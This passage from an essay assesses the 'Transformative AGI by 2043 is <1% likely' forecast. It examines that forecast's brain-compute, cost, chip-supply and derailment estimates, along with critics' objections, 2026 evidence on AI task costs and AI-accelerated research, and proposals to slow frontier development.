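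Electricity is an even harder limit. With cooling and supporting equipment, an H100 uses about ten cents of electricity an hour, so a million of them would cost $100,000 an hour to power even if the chips were free. A hundred million AGIs of this kind would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sanders wrote his doctorate on possible successors to the transistor, and the pair put the chance that one solves the problem at about 0.3 percent. That figure is the product of three estimates: a 20 percent chance that somebody invents a better device by about 2035, a 5 percent chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30 percent chance that companies can then scale it up in time.

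So if AGI at human cost exists by 2043, they are at least 99 percent sure the reason will be that it needs far less computing than a brain. They see arguments that it could. For example, an AI doing call-centre work could do without the sense of smell and two visual cortices that a human worker's brain keeps running. But early versions of a technology tend to be clumsy, and engineers still struggle to copy muscles or photosynthesis. Unable to choose, they put 10 percent on each of ten orders of magnitude. The middle eight cover everything within about four orders of magnitude of the brain figure, and the two at the ends also include anything more extreme.

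For computing per dollar, the forecast gives a 2 percent chance of no improvement on 2023, a 50 percent chance of a tenfold gain, a 40 percent chance of a hundredfold gain, a 6 percent chance of a thousandfold gain and a 2 percent chance of a gain of ten thousandfold or more.

| Computing an AGI needs (FLOPS) | Probability | Hardware gain required | Probability of that gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
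| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | 60% | over 10,000 times | about 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6 percent, which rounds to 16. The table counts only combinations that bring computing down to about $2.50 an hour or less. It leaves out combinations that cost about $25 an hour, which have a total probability of 9.8 percent, because they would use up the whole budget. This is a little too strict, since each of these combinations stands for a range of costs, part of which would be affordable. Counting half of their probability would raise the estimate for this step to about 20 percent.

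Nearly all of the 15.6 points come from the top two rows. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who tried the paper's online calculator was surprised by how much the result depended on the probabilities of these two lowest computing requirements. The calculator has users enter how much computing an AGI needs relative to a human brain, but it fixes the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. Someone who thinks an AGI will need about as much computing as a brain, and who is unaware of the dispute, will therefore unknowingly enter a very pessimistic forecast. The commenter guessed that allowing for uncertainty about the brain figure would double or triple the probability, even on the authors' own views.

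### Is the brain figure too high?

Christiano said he was probably more sceptical of this part of the paper than of any other. The upper brain figure amounts to about a million operations each time a synapse fires. He found the argument from proteins unconvincing because synapses have many functions besides computing. He also couldn't think of any useful computation that does so much work inside each unit and passes so little information between units. He thought something like even odds on whether neurons do that much computing would be more reasonable than the authors' confidence.

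His other objections compared the figure with what AI could already do. If the figure were right, imitating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of measurable perception tasks. He made the same argument about self-driving cars, which run on 10^14 FLOPS.

Sanders replied that these systems do less than they seem to. By some accounts half the brain takes part in vision, so if AI had mastered vision, AGI should need only about twice as much computing as vision systems use, which he thought was plainly false. He suggested that people are better at generalising from a few examples. A car that drives well on mapped streets might be using the equivalent of 0.1 percent of a brain, while driving anywhere might take 10 percent. He also pointed out that developers can train a system for longer so that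 it needs less computing to run. A billion miles of practice might produce a driver that needs very little computing, but nobody could afford the equivalent for every job.

The point about training is good, but the percentages don't justify the brain figure. Even a thousandth of 10^20 is 10^17, or 1,000 times what the cars use.

Christiano also argued from physics. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If each floating-point operation erases at least 16 bits, a brain doing 10^20 of them a second would have to use about 5 watts, which he put at nearly half of its power. He concluded that the paper implies that the brain runs close to the physical limit. Sanders, who had studied the limit for his doctorate, said that he and Allyn-Feuer did not believe the brain runs close to it. He asked why a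 multiplication must erase anything, since a computer could keep one of the two numbers alongside the product, and the discussion of this point ended there.

Christiano estimates that the upper figure of 10^21 would need about 50 watts, while a brain uses about 20. This doesn't prove the figure wrong, because 10^21 is an estimate of the computing needed to imitate a brain on a chip, and the brain itself needn't perform that many operations. But the computing needed to imitate a brain may be a poor guide to the computing needed to do the same job. For example, simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes vastly more computing than doing its sums. Beniaguev's network shows how much computing is enough to copy a neuron's signals, but an AGI may not need to copy them.

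Sanders denied assuming that an AGI must simulate neurons precisely, and said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain figure somewhat. A neuron that can fire 100 times a second may not carry 100 signals' worth of information. A smaller network might have reproduced the neuron equally well. And if it takes many artificial neurons to imitate a synapse, it probably also takes many synapses to imitate an artificial neuron. He estimated that lowering the figure by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability. This matches the table, where moving the whole distribution down by one order gives about 26 percent, and by two orders about 36 percent. The overall estimate would rise from 0.4 percent to 0.6 or 0.9 percent.

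Christiano withdrew his complaint that the paper ignored software more efficient than the brain after he saw that this possibility accounts for almost the whole 16 percent. But he still thought the spread was too narrow, because it has to cover both ignorance about the brain and 20 years of improvements in algorithms. He considered thousandfold gains from algorithms common over such a period.

### Carlsmith's estimate

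Open Philanthropy had already commissioned a long study of this question from one of its researchers. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does, and it gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. Another scales up from artificial systems that do the work of a small part of the brain, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit to set an upper bound. He concluded that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

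Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, give a 40 percent probability to an AGI needing 10^22 FLOPS or more. Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough with good software, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how much the AGIs of 2043 will actually use, which could be a lot more if those early systems are inefficient. But the gap between the estimates is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

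Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in his estimate. He is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists don't agree on the answer, and the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves around a computer, which are often the bottleneck. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that his low figures depend on counting neuron firings. His range still seems a better starting point than theirs, because it fits the performance of existing AI and theirs doesn't.

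Centring the distribution on 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS, and changing nothing else, raises the probability of the cost step from 16 to about 66 percent. The largest technical disagreement in the debate therefore changes the overall estimate by about a factor of four, from 0.4 to 1.6 percent.

### What AI work costs in 2026

Chips have improved at roughly the pace that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. During 2025 many cloud companies rented out H100s for $2 to $3 an hour, close to the $2.50 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used in their calculation. Nvidia's B200, which came out about two years after the H100, does a little over twice as much arithmetic per second but costs more to rent.

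The cost of getting a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that for language models it has dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. At a factor of 9, the cost would fall by five orders of magnitude in a little over five years. But these declines begin only after some model has reached that level. They suggest that an AGI would soon become much cheaper once it existed, but they can't be used to estimate what the first one would cost.

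Prices for whole tasks allow a more direct test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem is to calculate the "Page time" of a particular black-string model, which requires finding a paper about a similar case in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four, and solving them numerically without errors at the points where they become singular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, got 98 percent of the final answers right at an average cost of less than $3 a problem, compared with $200 for eight hours of human work at $25 an hour.

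This can be converted into the units of the cost step. At the 2023 price of computing, $3 buys about 4 × 10^18 operations. Spread over an eight-hour working day, that is about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOPS, or less than two millionths of the lower brain figure. If the expert needs only one hour and computing is now five times cheaper, the result is 6 × 10^15 FLOPS, which is still in the lowest row of the table. Unless OpenAI is selling at an enormous loss, the requirement for this kind of work therefore falls in the range to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10 percent probability.

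Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result by known techniques. Each problem has one answer that a computer can check. Choosing a good question and turning it into a calculation come earlier and are harder to test. The researchers also note that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

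Costs rise as the tasks get longer, though not by much. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost an average of $27 per task and ran for an average of 1.7 hours, or about $16 per hour. The most expensive 5 percent of runs cost more than $90. A smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged about $5 per task. These prices are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

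When a task is near the limit of what a model can do, failed attempts account for most of the cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. The model proved one conjecture and disproved another, and the other 66 attempts used up their budgets without a verified result. Counting the failures, each success cost roughly $10,000, which would pay for 400 hours of human work at $25 an hour. That is still a low price for a problem that mathematicians had left open, but the test doesn't show what it would cost to solve the other 66.

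Hourly prices for AI labour are meaningful only for jobs that AI can do, and the jobs it does first are likely to be the ones that suit it. This is the main limit on what such prices can show about "nearly all" work. An electronic calculator is better than a brain at arithmetic by many orders of magnitude, but that doesn't make plumbing cheap to automate. Physical work may need continuous video and fast reactions, and managing a company may need a memory that spans years. Either kind of work could cost far more per hour than a physics calculation.

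Even so, 16 percent is now hard to defend. The step assumes that the algorithms already exist, so its probability depends only on what they cost to run. Wherever anyone can compare AI with people, in vision, driving, programming or physics, AI has needed several orders of magnitude less computing than the brain figure. If the remaining jobs need a hundred times more computing than the physics problems did, they would still need only around 10^16 or 10^17 FLOPS, the two rows that account for nearly all of the step's probability. A probability above 50 percent seems reasonable, which would raise the overall estimate to about 1.2 percent or a little more.

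### Chips and power: 46 percent

Even cheap AGI would need enough chips to run on. Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold about 50 chips of the H100's size. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* considers a hypothetical late-2030s chip that does 100 times as much computing as an H100 for the same power and price. It then estimates how many wafers of these chips AGIs would need to do a tenth of the world's work, with that tenth being about a trillion hours a year.

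If each AGI needs 10^16 to 10^18 FLOPS, running them all would take 300,000 to 30 million wafers and 30 to 3,000 gigawatts of electricity. A gigawatt is the output of one large power station, and the United States generates about 500. The requirement for training is even more uncertain, at 20,000 to a billion wafers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the possibilities into seven equally likely cases and estimate the chance of meeting the requirements in each.

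| Wafers needed | Gigawatts needed | Chance of enough wafers | Chance of enough power | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

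The average of the last column is 46 percent.

The high cases are hard to meet because chip factories take three to five years to build and depend on scarce machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the tools that print the most advanced chips. Each costs about $200 million, and only about 150 existed by late 2022. During the chip shortage that began in 2020, carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone, and even with that much money at stake, the industry took about three years to catch up. However, Nvidia's AI chips used only about 0.5 percent of the world's most advanced wafers. In theory, production could grow a hundredfold without new factories if wafers used for phones and laptops went to AI chips instead.

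Success is nearly certain in three of the seven cases and nearly impossible in three others, so the 46 percent mostly reflects assumptions about how much computing AGI will need. Christiano made the same complaint, saying that this step depends on how good the algorithms are. Sanders agreed and said this was why he and his coauthor had averaged over a wide range of computing requirements. He accepted that a reader might reasonably give more weight to the low end.

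A stronger reason to leave out the three cases with the highest needs is that the step is supposed to assume AGI labour already costs less than $25 an hour, and those cases contradict that. A hundred million wafers hold 5 billion chips. At $2.50 an hour each, running them all year would cost about $110 trillion, or $110 for every hour of work the AGIs did. With a billion wafers, that hour would cost $1,100. The cost step, which is meant to leave room for training, has already counted such cases as failures. Without the top three cases, the average rises from 46 to 79 percent. The two lowest cases also fall below the paper's minimum for running the AGIs, and without those as well the average is 60 percent. The right figure probably lies between 60 and 79 percent, which would multiply the overall estimate by 1.3 to 1.7.

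The supply of computing power has grown quickly since 2023. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That equals 15 to 150 human brains if a brain runs at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS, or 15 million if it runs at Carlsmith's 10^15. The lower range is very hard to believe, because these chips trained every new AI model and answered every user in the world.

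Fifteen million H100s is still far short of the target. Doing a tenth of the world's work would take the equivalent of 2 billion to 200 billion. To reach the lower number by 2043, capacity would have to grow about 33 percent a year from January 2026, and to reach the higher one, about 75 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 150 percent a year since 2024. If that continued, the world would pass the lower number in about 2031 and the higher one in about 2036.

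This growth may well not continue. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, so it has already slowed a great deal, and electricity and money both limit it. By July 2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. That already exceeds the 10 gigawatts in the third row of the table, years before the late 2030s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had also worried that training might require 10 to 100 gigawatts in one place. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though part of that increase comes from more efficient chips.

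Funding may limit growth before chip supply does. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Growth of 150 percent a year can't last long that way unless AI starts to earn far more. But the lower target needs only 33 percent a year, and if AGI already existed at $25 an hour or less, it would be easy to find people to pay for it.

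## Must every step succeed, and what could speed progress up?

Even if AI becomes cheap and chips become plentiful, wars, bans and economic slumps could still delay transformative AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* covers these dangers in its last five steps, which together imply a 38 percent chance of meeting the deadline if everything else is on track.

### What the derailment steps measure

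The war step's 70 percent is the chance that war does not delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042, in a world on its way to transformative AGI, and a 75 percent chance that such a war would cause that delay. War therefore delays transformative AGI past the deadline in 0.40 × 0.75, or 30 percent, of cases. The depression step works the same way. They estimate a 0.5 percent chance of a severe depression each year, or about 10 percent over 20 years, and the step's 95 percent implies that about half of those depressions would cause a long enough delay.

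The war they discuss most is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips in 2023. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found it odd to assume that nobody could build transformative AI without TSMC. Sanders replied that he assumed only a delay of a handful of years. Nvidia would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, and Samsung would have to work out which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers would then have to redesign the chips for Samsung's equipment and fix early manufacturing faults. TSMC's other customers, such as Apple, would also be competing for space at Samsung, and investors might hesitate to pay for new factories until they knew whether the war would spread. By 2035 Nvidia might already be filling Samsung's factories as well as TSMC's, so it couldn't move its TSMC production there.

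This is a believable account of how a war could delay progress by several years. But Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that it describes the chip industry of 2023. An earlier step requires a massive increase in chip production, after which Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that he and Allyn-Feuer had perhaps stuck too closely to the current distribution of factories.

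Another commenter thought the derailment steps counted the same troubles several times, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War all seem to belong to one chain of causes. Sanders thought history's worst wars, pandemics and depressions looked fairly independent, and said each probability assumed the other derailments had not happened. The commenter may be right about the history, but the overlap can't change the total much. If the derailments overlapped as much as possible, the other four would occur only in worlds where regulation had already derailed progress. The chance of avoiding all five would then be 70 percent, and the overall estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.74 percent.

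### Is there time for a derailment?

Ngo also objected to the order of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the first five steps only about a 1 percent chance of finishing by 2043. If those steps finish in time, they will therefore probably do so just before the deadline, which leaves hardly any time for a later disaster. On that reading, the chance of derailment should be far below the paper's 62 percent.

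Sanders answered with the two-part calculation described earlier, in which the derailments strike before the first five steps are complete. This reverses the timing argument, because a world that would only just meet the deadline would miss it after even a short delay. Sanders said this was why his derailment probabilities were probably higher than Christiano's.

If a war began in 2035 and delayed everything by four years, transformative AGI that was due in 2041 would arrive in 2045 and miss the 2043 deadline. If it was due in 2037, it would arrive in 2041 and still count as a success. If it was due in 2034, it would have arrived before the war began.

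The estimated chance of derailment depends partly on how low the estimates for the earlier steps are. Anyone who expects faster progress should raise the probabilities of those steps and also lower the chance of derailment. If a reader gives the first five steps a 30 percent chance of all succeeding and leaves the derailment steps alone, the total is 0.30 × 0.38, or 11 percent. But early arrival leaves more time to absorb delays before 2043, and if that halves the chance of derailment from 62 to 31 percent, the total is 21 percent.

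Ngo suspected a remaining inconsistency because the paper sometimes assumes that AGI already exists when it estimates the risk of derailment, for example from engineered pandemics. Sanders agreed that it does, because he expects expensive or uneven AGI to appear well before the cheap, general kind that counts as transformative. That view is coherent, but an expensive AGI that existed for years could also help scientists remove the remaining obstacles. The paper has no step for this help, although it has one for the harm such an AGI might do.

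### The rerailment model

Ngo's main complaint was about this asymmetry. He proposed a third estimate, the probability of rerailment, by which he meant an event as extreme as a derailment that puts a world on track for transformative AGI when it otherwise was not. He gave three examples: an international race to build AGI, like the space race; a superintelligent but expensive AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs; and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5 percent chance of rerailing the world, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

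1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.14

Ngo kept the paper's own figures for everything else. A world has a 1 percent chance of being on track without any extreme event, and a 38 percent chance of then avoiding derailment. In the other 99 percent of cases it needs rerailing:

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = 0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 0.14

That is over 30 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If each event has only a 1 percent chance, the total is still about 3 percent.

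There is a flaw in this sum. Ngo defines a rerailed world as one that is now on track, yet he exempts it from the wars, bans and pandemics that threaten every other world on track. Applying the 38 percent to both kinds of world lowers his totals considerably:

| Chance of each rerailing event | Total by Ngo's sum | Total if rerailed worlds can also derail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
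| 5% | 14% | 5.7% |

Even the lower total for 5 percent is 14 times the paper's estimate.

Ngo anticipated a better objection. If the paper's figures for the first five steps are right, a world on track for transformative AI by 2043 is probably only just on track, while an off-track world may miss the date by decades. A depression that delays progress by three years can therefore make the first world miss the date, but a boom that speeds progress up by three years isn't enough for the second to meet it. Ngo accepted this but answered that off-track worlds are so common in the paper's model that even a very small chance of getting them back on track would account for most of the total probability.

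His arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the size of that small chance, and he chose his 5 percent figures for illustration. An economic boom seems unlikely to save several decades. An AGI that does science might, because it could speed up many kinds of work at once and keep doing so. Of his three examples, this one should get most of the probability.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly given any probability to such scenarios, that doing so leads to much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so". This is a large concession, since the paper maintains that it has not overlooked parallel paths. But it is only a partial one, because the paper's step probabilities already include some acceleration. For example, they are based on a world nearing transformative AGI building chip factories and power plants much faster than today,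 so adding a full 5 percent for a boom would count part of the same effect twice.

A war could also speed up AI progress as well as slow it. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, thought there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, with a higher chance if the war began by 2030 and almost none if it began in 2041. He noted that the paper has a separate step for a war's harmful effects, while any helpful effects must be counted in the other steps. He also doubted that depressions do much harm to AI research. Growth in papers, patents and the size of AI models had shown no obvious slowdown after past financial crises, so he guessed that about one severe crisis in ten would derail progress, compared with the paper's one in two. That change would raise the depression step from 95 to 99 percent, which would barely affect the overall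 forecast.

Christiano thought that disruptions slow technology down on the whole, but that they also tend to raise tiny probabilities by adding uncertainty. Both can be true, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster's probability for the arrival date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2070, with a standard deviation of 12 years. The deadline of 2043 is 27 years, or 2.25 standard deviations, before the centre, so the chance of arrival by then is 1.2 percent. The forecaster then takes into account wars, booms and breakthroughs, which delay arrival by three years on average but also widen the standard deviation to 18 years. The deadline is now 30 years, or 1.67 standard deviations, before the centre, and the chance rises to 4.8 percent. A list of derailments includes the average delay but leaves out the extra spread.

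### When one success makes up for another failure

Christiano's objection to the whole method was that it treats amounts as hurdles. Imagine five independent quantities, each with a normal distribution. Each has a 1/2 chance of exceeding its mean, so the chance that all five do is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32

or about 3 percent. But the sum of the five is also normally distributed, and it has a 1/2 chance of exceeding its own mean. If a project needs only a large enough total, 1/2 is the right answer and 1/32 is far too low, because a shortfall in one quantity matters less when another does unusually well.

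Christiano pointed out that Sanders's defence, that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, doesn't help here. The five quantities are independent, so the conditional probability that one exceeds its mean, given that the others do, is still 1/2. The product is still 1/32, which is correct for the wrong event, that all five exceed their means.

The clearest trade-off in AI is between algorithms and computing power. Suppose AGI requires a gain of five orders of magnitude, and forecasters expect three from algorithms and two from hardware, with even odds of doing better or worse on each. The chance of success is 25 percent if both gains must meet expectations, but 50 percent if only the total matters and the uncertainties are symmetrical.

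This problem affects the paper less than the comparison of 1/32 with 1/2 would suggest, because the cost step already adds up gains from software and hardware, and the chip step averages over a wide range of needs. But the paper doesn't account for trade-offs between steps. A system that learns slowly can still meet the deadline if it is invented early. A very capable AI can manage with clumsier robots. Fast progress can make up for years lost to a war. Christiano came to read the war step's 70 percent as a factor by which considering war lowers a forecast, and said it would make as much sense to list the considerations that raise the forecast.

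Ngo made a related point about the first five steps. He saw better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots as aspects of a single trend, which would also increase the supply of chips and power and benefit from that increase. He therefore expected other ways of dividing up the problem to give very different results.

But trade-offs have limits. Better software alone can't do physical work such as unblocking a drain, so doing nearly all valuable work requires at least adequate robots. This makes robots a stricter requirement than chips. A forecast should combine algorithms and computing into a single estimate of cost and date, and treat physical work as a separate condition.

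### AI that speeds up AI research

In his exchange with Christiano, Sanders suggested that their biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. The world may look much as the paper describes if self-improvement is slow, but fast self-improvement could make progress outrun current trends. The paper's step probabilities would then look too low and too independent of one another. Christiano agreed that this was their biggest disagreement, and thought that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI.

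Sanders expected some acceleration, but thought it would mostly continue the gains that better software tools had brought for decades. OpenAI had about 400 employees when he wrote. If AI did half their work, he said, they could do the work of 800 people. He thought that would be great but not path-breaking, because the half that AI couldn't do would limit overall progress. Even human-level AI at human prices might not change much at first, he argued. AI companies could have hired more of the millions of clever people who were not working on AI research but didn't, so he inferred that a shortage of such people was not the constraint. Grunewald replied that such an AI would be worth far more than a person at the same price, because it could work around the clock, pass its knowledge to other AIs and make copies of itself.

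Sanders also offered a rough economic argument. Suppose research depends equally on labour (L) and on capital (K), which here means mostly computers for running experiments. A standard formula for research output (R) is then

R = K^0.5 × L^0.5

If AI makes each researcher four times as productive and the number of computers stays the same, output doubles (4^0.5 = 2). If ideas also become harder to find, the gain is smaller. Sanders concluded that even a fourfold boost to labour might not be that path-breaking.

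By 2026, researchers were reporting that AI had already made them more productive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold in a document Anthropic published on its Mythos Preview model and about twofold in a METR study. Anthropic and METR both urge great caution about these figures, since people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a more than twofold productivity gain.

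The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one.) METR attributed most of the speed-up, with some doubt, to AI doing AI research. It saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the finding.

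Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted different curves to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so this result doesn't show that AI was doing the research.

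OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's internal record of how its models scored on log-perplexity. The score measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here OpenAI's own code, after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the score had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

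The factor of seven counts against Sanders, but it may not be decisive. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so the comparison is with an unusually flat period. Most progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure does not cover. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in this first stage of training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

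Some tests found much weaker effects. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment from July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent of improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already very fast version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI gets better results than people do for the same money, was between $0 and $3,300. Stronger models have come out since, but in this test skill at programming did not automatically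 bring skill at finding new ideas.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messy. By his account, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular extrapolations predicted. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of full automation within a year or so. It is a weaker reason to doubt that research will double in speed, since that could happen while AI still fails at most long projects.

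The paper's forecasts for later years give a rough idea of how faster progress would change the probability for 2043. Sanders guessed 3 percent for 2053, and the paper gives 41 percent for 2100. If everything in the forecast moved at twice its expected speed from the end of 2026, the 16 years to January 2043 would contain 32 years of progress, reaching the point the original forecast expected by about 2059. A straight line between the two probabilities gives about 8 percent for that year. At three times the expected speed, the equivalent year is about 2075 and the probability is about 21 percent. At 1.3 times, the equivalent year is about 2047 and the probability is below 3 percent.

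These figures are probably too high, since faster AI research doesn't speed up the physical construction of chip factories, and the original forecasts already assumed some acceleration. They are too low if the speed-up continues to grow. Even so, they show that Sanders could be right about his formula but wrong about its importance, because even a doubling, though not an explosion, would greatly change a forecast that the world will miss a deadline by decades.

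### Regulation and the proposals to slow down

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30 percent chance of derailing transformative AGI. Ngo first thought this too high, because strict regulation would slow progress on algorithms and hardware, so a world where those steps had succeeded would probably not have it. Sanders explained that "on track" meant on track if nothing intervened, and Ngo then said he didn't necessarily disagree with the number. He still preferred to leave regulation out, because he usually wants to tell people what will happen if nobody acts. Without this step, the paper's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.57 percent.

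In 2023 the calls for AI companies to slow down deliberately came mostly from outsiders, but by late 2026 the companies' own leaders were proposing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

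Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, not far below the level at which the mathematical results began.

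These two plans could have very different effects on the 2043 deadline. If companies went through ten of Amodei's waiting periods, they would lose 600 to 900 days, or about two years. That would push transformative AGI past the deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last two years or so before it. Pachocki's limits would last as long as the safety research took, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will advance quickly enough to allow the full potential speed of progress. Such limits could plausibly hold for many years if governments enforced them.

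Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rival laboratories, and developers who release their models for anyone to download, would accept such limits. Differences in training data and in how models divide up text also make scores hard to compare between companies. The AI companies have agreed to develop safety standards under the White House Accords, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that its call for pacing does not describe its own plans for developing or releasing models.

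A 30 percent chance of derailment by regulation still looks reasonable, and it may be the soundest of the five derailment figures. The regulatory proposals make a slowdown more likely than it seemed in 2023. But they were made because AI was advancing so quickly, so the scenarios most likely to bring strict rules are also the ones with the most years to spare before 2043.

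## Does multiplying many steps force a low answer?

Christiano and Ngo criticised the structure of this estimate, while other readers distrusted the whole method. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected the paper of committing the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, coined that name in 2016 for reaching a misleadingly low probability by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example was an election forecast.

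### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the election forecaster who ran the website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2.

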